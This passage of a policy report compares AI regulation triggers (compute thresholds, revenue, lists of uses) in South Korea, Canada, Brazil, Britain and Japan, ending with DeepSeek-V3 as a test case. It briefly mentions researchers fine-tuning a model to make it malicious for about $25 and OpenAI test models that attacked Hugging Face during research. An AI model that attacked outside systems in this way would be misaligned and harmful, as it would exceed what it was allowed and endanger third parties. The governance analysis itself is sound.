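The laboratory also needs a Korean representative if its 20 million dollars in revenue comes from AI services. That is about 29 billion won at the exchange rate Cooley uses, nearly three times the threshold for AI revenue. If the laboratory earned only 5 million dollars, or about 7 billion won, it would not need a representative unless it had more than a million daily users in Korea.

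### Criticism from industry and civil society

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, wants South Korea to drop the compute threshold. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute does not reliably predict risk. The paper proposes that the country's AI safety institute test systems after release in high-impact sectors, monitor incidents and publish the findings. It also proposes replacing the paperwork for high-impact AI with measurable targets that each ministry sets for its own field.

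Tests after release would reveal problems that compute figures cannot, including in small models such as Shrike, but they come too late to require a developer to assess a dangerous model before release. Under the decree, a large training run alone does not bring a model under Article 32, which partly resolves ITIF's objection. The decree does not address dangerous models below the threshold, for which ITIF's tests would be more useful.

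Civil society groups think the law protects people too little. Lee reports that they complain of ineffective thresholds and weak accountability, and that the national human rights commission warned that unclear wording in the decree would create loopholes. The safety duty was open to such criticism because, as the ministry described it in September 2025, it applied to no existing model. The ministry answered that models covered by the duty would soon appear.

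That answer has held up fairly well. According to the projection used earlier, the largest training runs passed 10^26 in early 2025, so the ministry may have been wrong that no model met the standard. By late 2026, the leading models of several foreign companies probably meet the compute threshold. Whether Article 32 applies to many of them now depends mostly on how the ministry interprets the other two conditions.

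The penalties support the critics' case better. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 21,000 dollars, which is 0.015% of the cost of 10^26 operations at 2 dollars per chip-hour. According to Cooley, companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection or violating a corrective order. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only after it ignores a corrective order. But the ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, which is a much stronger threat than the fine.

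### The grace period and the first year

The ministry promised in September 2025 not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect, but said it could still investigate companies and issue corrective orders. The trade group CCIA (2025) asked for a wider moratorium on enforcement. It pointed out that the decree and about 400 pages of guidelines would not be final until December at the earliest, weeks before the law applied. A December survey by Startup Alliance found that 98% of 101 Korean AI startups did not feel ready to comply.

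The ministry then widened the grace period. According to Shin & Kim, it now investigates only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The first year has therefore provided little evidence of whether the duties work, but companies' questions show where the law is unclear. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency, according to 조 (2026) in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Companies also remained confused about the criteria for high-impact AI.

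Legislators have started to propose changes to both tracks. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, as 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate AI models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, which could cover a model like Shrike. Another would add AI that strongly influences job assignments and personnel management to the high-impact list, which now includes hiring but not the treatment of workers once hired.

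The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The grace period could end on 22 January, so companies may face fines before they have the new criteria. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government for an extension for this reason, according to 김's *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다* (2026). Lee would prefer to raise the penalties and phase in enforcement, which would let the ministry start with the clearest duties instead of postponing all of them.

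## Canada and Brazil: duties triggered by use

Canada's government and Brazil's Senate drafted AI bills whose main duties, like those in South Korea's rules on high-impact AI, depend on what people use a system for. Neither bill has a compute threshold. Canada's bill died in January 2025. Brazil's passed the Senate in December 2024 but was still waiting for a vote in the Chamber of Deputies in late November 2026.

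### Canada's missing definition

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which Innovation Minister François-Philippe Champagne introduced in June 2022. Most of AIDA's duties applied to "high-impact systems", defined as those that met "the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations", but no such regulations existed. In a March 2023 debate, transcribed on openparliament.ca, one member of Parliament called this a tautology and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant. The law firm Blakes pointed out that the bill also didn't define "material harm", which companies would have to report.

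Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications new law will* that the government planned to write the regulations in the two years after the bill passed. Businesses and digital rights advocates both found this too vague. A company that knew what its system was for could still have waited two years to learn whether it had any duties.

### The seven classes of use

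Champagne promised amendments in September 2023 and sent the full text to the House of Commons industry committee on 28 November. Under the new definition, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), a system was high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that at least one of its intended uses fell within a listed class.

| Class of use | Government's main reason |
|---|---|
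| Employment decisions, from recruitment to dismissal | AI can repeat the biases in past hiring data |
| Whether to provide services to a person, of what type, at what cost and in what order | Companies have discriminated before, for example by refusing services to whole neighbourhoods |
| Biometric identification (except to authenticate a consenting person) and assessment of behaviour or state of mind | People cannot change most biometric features, and such systems can be biased by race and gender |
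| Moderating or ranking content on online platforms | Effects on free expression and on society as a whole |
| Health care and emergency services, except medical devices | Risks to health and safety, and possible discrimination |
| Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party to a case | Severe consequences for people's freedom and rights |
| Helping police and other peace officers do their work | Effects of police powers on human rights |

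The government left out medical devices because Health Canada already assessed them before sale. Therefore, Curlew, the invented tumour-detection model from the South Korean example, probably would not have counted as high-impact in Canada.

The cabinet could add, change or remove classes by regulation. It would have to consider the risks of a use, how severe and widespread the harm might be, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. A new AI and Data Commissioner could order a company to hand over its own assessment of whether its system was high-impact, which would have made it harder for companies to decide quietly that the law did not apply to them. The Commissioner would then have to reply in writing with reasons.

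### General-purpose systems of any size

The amendments also created separate duties for general-purpose systems, those designed to be used or adapted for many purposes in many fields. Before first offering such a system, a developer had to assess the effects of every reasonably foreseeable use, reduce the risks, test whether its precautions worked and have a qualified third party check its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the developer also had to use its best efforts to ensure that people could identify the output as AI-generated.

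The government justified these duties by citing the range of uses such systems have and the number of people they reach. Its main example was disinformation, whereas the American frontier laws are mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The duties applied equally to a leading model and a small chatbot. However, the bill let later regulations distinguish between categories of system, and the government could probably have used that power to add a size threshold.

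The rule for modified systems did not depend on compute either. A change created a new general-purpose system if it could introduce different risks, weaken the developer's precautions or make the published description inaccurate. The fine-tuning that researchers used to turn the model malicious, for about $25, would have met this test, although it used far less compute than the European Commission's one-third indicator. But a small firm that taught a chatbot a new language might also have made the description inaccurate, and would then have needed a new third-party assessment.

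### Objections and the end of the bill

The lawyer Barry Sookman argued that the list still did not settle how much risk made a system high-impact, and he called its classes vague and open-ended in *Government proposals to amend AIDA* (2023). A March 2024 brief to the industry committee, *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), objected to the definition, and in particular to the word "services". Read literally, the services class covers a hotel's software for setting room prices.

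The government answered that a low-risk use would need correspondingly little effort to reduce its risks. That only partly helps the hotel's software supplier, who would still have to assess the system, write a manual and keep records. A condition requiring a significant effect on people, like the one in South Korea's law, would have excluded many such cases.

Witnesses also disagreed about whether to regulate general-purpose AI separately. The amendments kept general-purpose and high-impact systems as two categories and allowed a system to belong to both. However, one witness told the committee that the amendments defined general-purpose AI as high-impact, according to openparliament.ca.

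The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to KYE Protocol's *AIDA*. Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister that May and said in June that the government would put less emphasis on regulation.

### Brazil's two lists

A commission of jurists drafted the basis of Brazil's Bill 2338 in 2022, and Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. The amended text (Brazil's National Congress, 2024) bans systems that pose "excessive risk" and regulates "high-risk" ones.

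The bill bans AI for these purposes:

- inducing people to behave in ways that harm them or others, or exploiting their vulnerabilities to do so
- predicting from someone's personality, characteristics or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime
- producing or spreading child sexual abuse material
- universal scoring of people by public authorities for access to services, if illegitimate or disproportionate
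- autonomous weapons
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people and recapturing fugitives

The high-risk list has twelve entries:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity networks
- student admissions, decisive assessments and monitoring
- hiring, promotion, dismissal and management of workers
- access to essential public and private services
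- priority of emergency calls
- help for judges in establishing facts and applying the law
- self-driving vehicles in public places
- help with medical diagnosis and procedures
- police searches of large datasets for behavioural patterns
- official assessment of evidence, and prediction of offences from personal profiles
- emotion recognition from biometric data
- border control

Some entries have further conditions. Medical systems, for example, count only if they pose a significant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. The bill also exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the decision, which removes some of the trivial cases that Canada's classes would have covered.

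The two lists conflict because both include crime prediction. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society groups, asks deputies in its paper *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) to resolve the conflict by banning predictions based on personal profiles.

Brazil's data protection authority and industry regulators could add high-risk uses under the bill. A use would have to meet only one of ten criteria, which include discrimination, harm to children, a history of damage, and a high potential for systemic damage, such as to cybersecurity. Before adding a use, the authorities would have to consult the public and analyse the effects of the change.

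A developer "may" assess its system's risk level before release, and gets favourable treatment if it does. The coalition wants to make this assessment compulsory. A high-risk system's duties still apply if the developer skips the assessment, but regulators have more trouble finding the system. Regulators can request an assessment, reclassify a system after hearing from its developer, and order a fuller study of its effects on rights.

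### What the Senate removed

The bill's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, weakened it in stages. Brasil de Fato reported that lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, along with resistance from the right, had blocked an earlier attempt to hold a committee vote. On 28 November 2024 Gomes removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that the confederation had asked for these removals.

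The committee's text of 5 December also removed risks to information integrity, free expression and the democratic process from the criteria for adding high-risk uses. Gomes justified this change as a way to protect free expression. The text added an article leaving rules on online content, including AI moderation and recommendation, to a separate law. It also deleted a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before commercial release.

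Earlier versions also listed large-scale content recommendation and credit scoring as high-risk, and the coalition wants both restored. Canada's list named content ranking explicitly and covered lending through its services class. The banking federation and the São Paulo industry federation backed the final committee report, as did the coalition, so the cuts probably helped the bill pass.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk in Brazil

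The bill has separate rules for general-purpose AI. It defines systemic risk as potential harmful effects from general-purpose and generative AI "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". Unlike the EU's definition, it sets no compute threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Someone has to judge the model's likely effects, which is difficult when nobody has tested it.

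The ban on harmful purposes is also a poor fit for general-purpose models. The coalition objects that the ban depends on a system's purpose, so a tool that can produce child abuse material might escape it if the developer built the tool for something else. Another paragraph requires all developers to take measures against the banned uses, which gives a chatbot's developer some responsibility. The coalition's proposal to ban tools that can produce such material, whatever their purpose, would be clearer.

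### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Brazil's Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). By July the vote had been delayed until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). At the start of October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

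In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, the columnist Matheus Leitão (2026) blames deputies who side with the large platforms. He describes the platforms' strategy as delaying the vote and, if that fails, leaving risk classification and copyright to later regulation. That fallback would give Brazil the same problem as Canada's 2022 bill, which legislators had to vote on without knowing which systems it would cover.

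### A hiring tool and an untested large model

Suppose a small company uses 10^20 operations to train Siskin, a tool that ranks job applicants. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $139. Siskin would use a millionth of the American compute threshold, so no frontier law would cover it.

Both use-based bills would regulate Siskin. In Canada, its developer would have to assess and reduce the risk of bias before selling it, and an employer using it would have to supervise it and publish a description. These duties applied only to international or interprovincial trade, so a purely local employer might not have been covered. In Brazil, applicants could also demand an explanation, challenge the result and ask for a human review. Brazil's bill would probably exempt Siskin if it only converted applications to a standard format.

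Suppose the low-revenue laboratory from the California example has not tested its large language model, here called Osprey, for dangerous abilities. The next table shows how the laws apply to both models, using California's SB 53 as the compute-based law.

| Situation | Canada's amended bill | Brazil's Senate text | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer ranks applicants with Siskin | High-impact duties | High-risk duties | No duties |
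| The laboratory keeps Osprey for research | No duties | No duties | Lower-tier duties |
| The laboratory releases Osprey as a chatbot | General-purpose duties, including tests before release | General-purpose rules, with systemic risk left to judgement | Lower-tier duties, including a basic public report |
| An employer uses Osprey to reject applicants | High-impact duties as well | High-risk duties as well | No duties for the employer |

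Canada's bill would have been stricter than California's law at release. The laboratory would have had to assess Osprey's foreseeable uses and test its precautions before offering it to Canadians, whereas California requires a developer with so little revenue only to publish basic facts. Before release, however, California's law is the only one of the three that applies, and the laboratory would have to report any critical safety incident Osprey caused during research there.

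Use-based lists can also miss dangerous systems after release. Shrike, the hypothetical model that breaks into power companies' networks, fits none of Canada's seven classes. If it was not general-purpose, the minister could not even have used the emergency power to stop systems that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm. Brazil's authorities could add such a use to their list under the cybersecurity criterion, but probably only after learning that the model existed.

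### The case for leaving size out

The Canadian government said its amendments started from the right to equality and freedom from discrimination, and its explanation does not discuss compute. Size is a poor guide to the risk of discrimination, as Siskin illustrates. The government also expected police and hospital systems to need different precautions, which a single threshold could not provide.

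Zanatta and Rielli, whose organisation contributed to the jurists' draft in Brazil, similarly favour matching the weight of regulation to "the level of risk in a given context". Coalizão Direitos na Rede argues against exempting small companies from the high-risk duties because large groups could leave risky products to start-ups and buy them later, avoiding the duties during development. Companies could use the same tactic to get around a revenue threshold like California's.

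These are good reasons to regulate hiring, lending and policing by use, but they do not address Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that some dangers arise in training, before anyone has chosen a use. The Canadian government partly accepted this objection when it wrote separate duties for general-purpose systems, because it expected people to use them in ways their developers had not planned.

Both bills nevertheless do not cover research and development before release, except that Brazil's covers tests under real-world conditions. OpenAI would probably have had no duties under either bill before its test models attacked Hugging Face.

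Drafters could close this gap by starting the general-purpose duties when training begins. They would then need to exempt the many small experiments that universities and companies run. At that stage a model has no users and no reliable test results, so planned compute or spending would be the most practical basis for an exemption.

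## The United Kingdom and Japan: no compute threshold in statute

Neither Britain nor Japan had put a compute threshold into law by early December 2026. In 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, and Japan started the Hiroshima Process, through which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems. By early 2024 politicians in both countries were considering binding rules that would apply only to the largest or most capable models.

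Ministers and officials gave several reasons, and few of them concern compute as a measure.

| Reason | Government | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Early rules could quickly become outdated | UK | Measurement |
| Early rules could hold back innovation | UK | Growth |
| A national law could cost the country access to foreign models | UK | Trade and relations with the United States |
| Existing laws and voluntary guidelines should come first | Japan | Legal method |
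| The country needs to develop and use more AI | Japan | Growth |

### Britain's two-part threshold

The Conservative government set out its first approach in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in March 2023. Existing regulators would apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields. The government wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, so it did not need to decide which models were large. It also argued that rigid new legal requirements could hold back innovation.

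This approach was a poor fit for models with many uses. Regulators often enforce rules against the organisations that deploy AI, but deployers may not be best placed to understand or reduce the risks of a highly capable model. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the government acknowledged this problem in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation. In that response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered binding rules for the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems, with possible duties ranging from following the five principles to obtaining a licence.

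The government suggested identifying these systems by forecasting their capabilities from what Cooley calls "a combination of two indirect indicators". These were training compute and capability benchmarking, meaning tests in particular areas of risk. The government gave no figure for either, and "combination" could mean that a system had to meet both criteria or only one.

Suppose the government had chosen a threshold of 10^26 operations and a test of hacking ability. A rule that applied only to models meeting both criteria would have missed Shrike, the invented model that breaks into power companies' networks, because it took only 5 × 10^25 operations to train. It would also have missed Kestrel, the satellite-image model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations but can't write software. A rule that applied to models meeting either criterion would have covered both.

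The UK government decided not to legislate yet. According to Mayer Brown's *A principles-based approach* (2024), it worried that measures introduced too soon could fail to address the risks, become outdated, stifle innovation and keep people from benefiting from AI. Only the worry about outdated rules has much to do with how to measure a model, and the government had already proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could change quickly. Officials can change a binding threshold quickly only if a law gives them that power, so this worry is a better argument for a flexible law than for no law.

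### The bill that Labour promised

Labour won the July 2024 election after pledging binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its plans for new laws, the government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). Technology secretary Peter Kyle repeated the commitment on 26 July, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025).

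The term "most powerful" would have needed a definition, but the government had not even published a consultation after a year in office, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Kyle had meanwhile warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, so the delay does not mean he thought the risks were small.

In 2025 the government postponed the bill by at least a year because it wanted a broader law that also covered copyright, Tech Monitor reported. Adding copyright probably made the bill harder to finish, since it affects far more companies than rules for a few developers would. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, as noted by IAPP (2026), a professional association for privacy specialists.

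Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later that year. In September a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). But Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, soon said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

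Narayan argued that Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, called the copyright claim an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the law does not forbid the training itself. Narayan's argument also does not cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which are the ones British people mostly use.

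### Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute

Instead of a statutory trigger, Britain relies mainly on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Leading developers let AISI test their models before release, but no law requires them to.

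Voluntary testing has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because AISI can examine a model of any size if its developer agrees. It could test Shrike as readily as a model twenty times larger. Voluntary testing also gives officials access to models before release, which California's SB 53 does not.

AISI's tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI also found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. These results show that independent testers can discover dangerous abilities, and they support Narayan's argument that the government can't rely solely on companies to assess their own models. But AISI may not see every model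 that matters, because a developer with something to hide can decline testing.

AISI is also small compared with the industry it examines. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, put AISI's funding at £80 million a year and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

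### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American official justified the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies", and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. AISI reportedly didn't receive Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna before their release on 22 September either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

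The Trump administration later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. The episode showed that AISI's access depends on the American government as well as the companies, and that Britain had no legal means to insist on it.

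In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), as critics had, that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, legal powers to obtain models and a power to stop a release. It recommended new laws and an international convention.

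A legal duty to test models before selling them in Britain might not have prevented what happened in September. It would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to some American organisations. Companies whose models went on general sale would have had to choose between following the White House's request and selling in Britain. They might have kept the models out of Britain until the Americans had finished testing.

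### The fear of losing access to American models

Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds made this risk his main argument against legislation on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but no one to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

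A law that identified models by benchmark scores or company revenue would carry the same risk, because the duty itself might drive developers away, however the law decides who has it. None of this is therefore an objection to training compute as a criterion.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so other laws or commercial decisions must explain its 7%. The EU has the AI Act, yet its figure is only four percentage points higher, and its strict privacy and competition rules could also account for that difference.

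The risk therefore seems real but modest, and it would depend on what the law required. A company might delay a release if it had to wait months for a British licence. It would have much less reason to do so if Britain only asked for the safety documents it already prepares for California or the EU. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

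Reynolds also differs in emphasis from Metreweli, the chief of MI6. On 5 December Metreweli called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, and compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The government plans to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham has said he wants the agreement to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, but also wants to be able to introduce protections before the talks finish. Any agreement on testing would still have to specify which models it covers.

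### A use trigger in the cyber bill

In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns companies that run essential services. According to Smith, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

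This trigger depends on who uses a model, so it could cover a small model that helps run a power grid but probably not a much larger one that only writes marketing copy. Shrike attacks power companies but does not supply them, so the clause would probably not cover it unless an essential service also used it.

Smith opposes the clause, complaining that it gives ministers very broad discretion and that Parliament had little time to examine it. The first complaint is fair, because a developer that doesn't know which essential services use its model could not predict whether ministers would treat it as a critical supplier.

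The clause would also give the government some of the power over testing that Reynolds rejected in December, but the government would use it case by case rather than impose a duty on every frontier developer. The bill was still before Parliament, and the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

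### Japan's draft for large foundation models

Japan came closer to adopting a size threshold. In February 2024, members of an AI project team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". According to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Newsletter No. 004* (2024), the government would have designated and regulated developers of foundation models "of a certain scale and purpose". The phrase suggests that models would have had to meet both a scale and a purpose criterion, with the exact scale to be set later.

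The team also planned penalties for developers such as OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Japan’s ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*. In May the government was considering similar rules for large Japanese and foreign companies, which might have had to report risks or pay fines (Allan, 2024, *Japan Mulls Regulations for AI Development, Nikkei Says*).

The AI bill that Japan's cabinet approved on 28 February 2025 has no size threshold, and it asks companies to cooperate with government policy without giving them specific duties. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) called it "unexpectedly short and abstract". Parliament passed it as the AI Promotion Act on 28 May, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*.

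The Act has no penalties. If a company fails to cooperate, the government can give it guidance and, where necessary, publish its name, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Under the 2024 draft, the government could probably have designated the developer of Osprey, the invented language model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and fined it for ignoring the rules. Under the Act, the worst the developer faces is bad publicity, which may worry only a well-known company.

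### Why Japan chose cooperation

A December 2024 paper from Japan's Cabinet Office describes the American reporting rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Japanese officials chose to rely on existing laws, guidelines for businesses and the Hiroshima Process. The IAPP similarly describes the Act as depending on business cooperation and current law.

Existing law works better for some AI risks than for others. Japan's privacy and copyright laws apply to an AI company whatever the size of its models. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network, criminal law can punish that person afterwards, but it does not require the developer to test the model first. The Hiroshima code recommends that developers find and reduce such risks before release. It covers "the most advanced AI systems" without giving a compute figure. This causes few problems while the code is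 voluntary, because a company that wrongly decides it isn't covered breaks no law, but a law with fines would need a clearer boundary.

The government's other main reason was growth. Baker McKenzie cites a 2024 government survey in which only 9% of individuals and 47% of companies in Japan used generative AI. The firm suggests that public concern about safety may be one cause, since only 13% of people felt safe using AI under current law. Low usage is a reason to promote AI, but the 13% figure is also an argument for stronger rules, because people who distrust the current law are unlikely to be reassured by a decision to keep relying on it.

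Japan's government approved its first AI Basic Plan under the Act on 23 December 2025. The plan guides the government's own policy and places no duties on developers, so a company that trains a model in Japan with 10^27 operations still has no legal duty to report it based on the amount of compute used.

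## DeepSeek-V3 as a test of the thresholds

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that anyone can download. It performed about as well as several leading American models of the time, but its training took only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's compute threshold and a thirtieth of the usual American one.

### The compute and the 5.576 million dollars

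The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to calculate the training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters, most of them in subnetworks called experts, and uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula 6ND gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Later training stages took less than 5% of the chip time and would raise the total to about 3.4 × 10^24.

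In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) criticized laws for not specifying how to count compute for mixture-of-experts models, and recommended including all the experts. This would not change the total for DeepSeek-V3, because each token trains only the experts that process it. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but most of those operations were never performed.

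The chip records are consistent with this result. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips could have performed at most 10^25 operations in that time, so the result implies utilisation of about a third. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which doubles the peak speed and raises the upper limit to 2 × 10^25. From the chip records alone, a regulator could therefore have ruled out that training reached the 10^26 threshold, but not that it reached the EU's threshold of 10^25.

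The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek acknowledged, earlier research and test runs. SB 1047's cost test would have excluded the same expenses, so the figure is close to what the test would have counted. DeepSeek-V3 would have reached $100 million only if the rental price had been about $36 per chip-hour.

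DeepSeek-V3 cost less to train because it needed fewer operations, not because each operation was especially cheap. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about 170 million dollars. Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on a similar number of tokens but used all 405 billion of its parameters for each one, so its training took about 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's.

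### How it compared with the models of 2024

DeepSeek compared DeepSeek-V3 with four models from other companies. The next table includes three of them, and its last row adds Epoch AI's compute estimates for the two closed models.

| Test (score in %) | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
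| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |

Looking back in 2026, SemiAnalysis similarly gave DeepSeek-V3 a composite score of 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4o, which scores 129 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, compared with 158 for GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

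The comparison with Llama is the most reliable, because Meta published its model's size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI inferred the compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely from their benchmark scores, so those estimates aren't independent evidence of how much more compute the two models needed to reach the same scores as DeepSeek-V3. The benchmarks also measure ordinary skills, not whether DeepSeek-V3 could help someone build a weapon.

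### What each trigger would have done

The next table applies each test as if DeepSeek had been within the law's reach when it released the model.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Covered? | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations (Executive Order 14110, SB 53) | 3% of the threshold | No | None that matters |
| More than 10^25 FLOP (EU presumption) | 33% of the threshold | No | Compute used to generate training data |
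| More than $100 million in training cost (SB 1047) | About $5.6 million | No | None that matters |
| More than $500 million in revenue (SB 53) | Unknown | No, because the law also requires 10^26 operations | Revenue of DeepSeek and its affiliates |
| Distillation (RAISE Act as passed in June 2025) | Cost above $5 million, but original model probably too small | Almost certainly not | Compute of the original model, and DeepSeek's total spending |
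| Designation (EU AI Act) | Possible on its capabilities or reach | Only if the Commission decided so | Number of EU users, and tests of dangerous abilities |

Including the missing figure for the compute used to generate training data would not change the result under the EU test. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on 1.5 million examples. Even if each attempt at an example took 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek discarded nine attempts out of ten, generating them would have added only about 10^22 FLOP.

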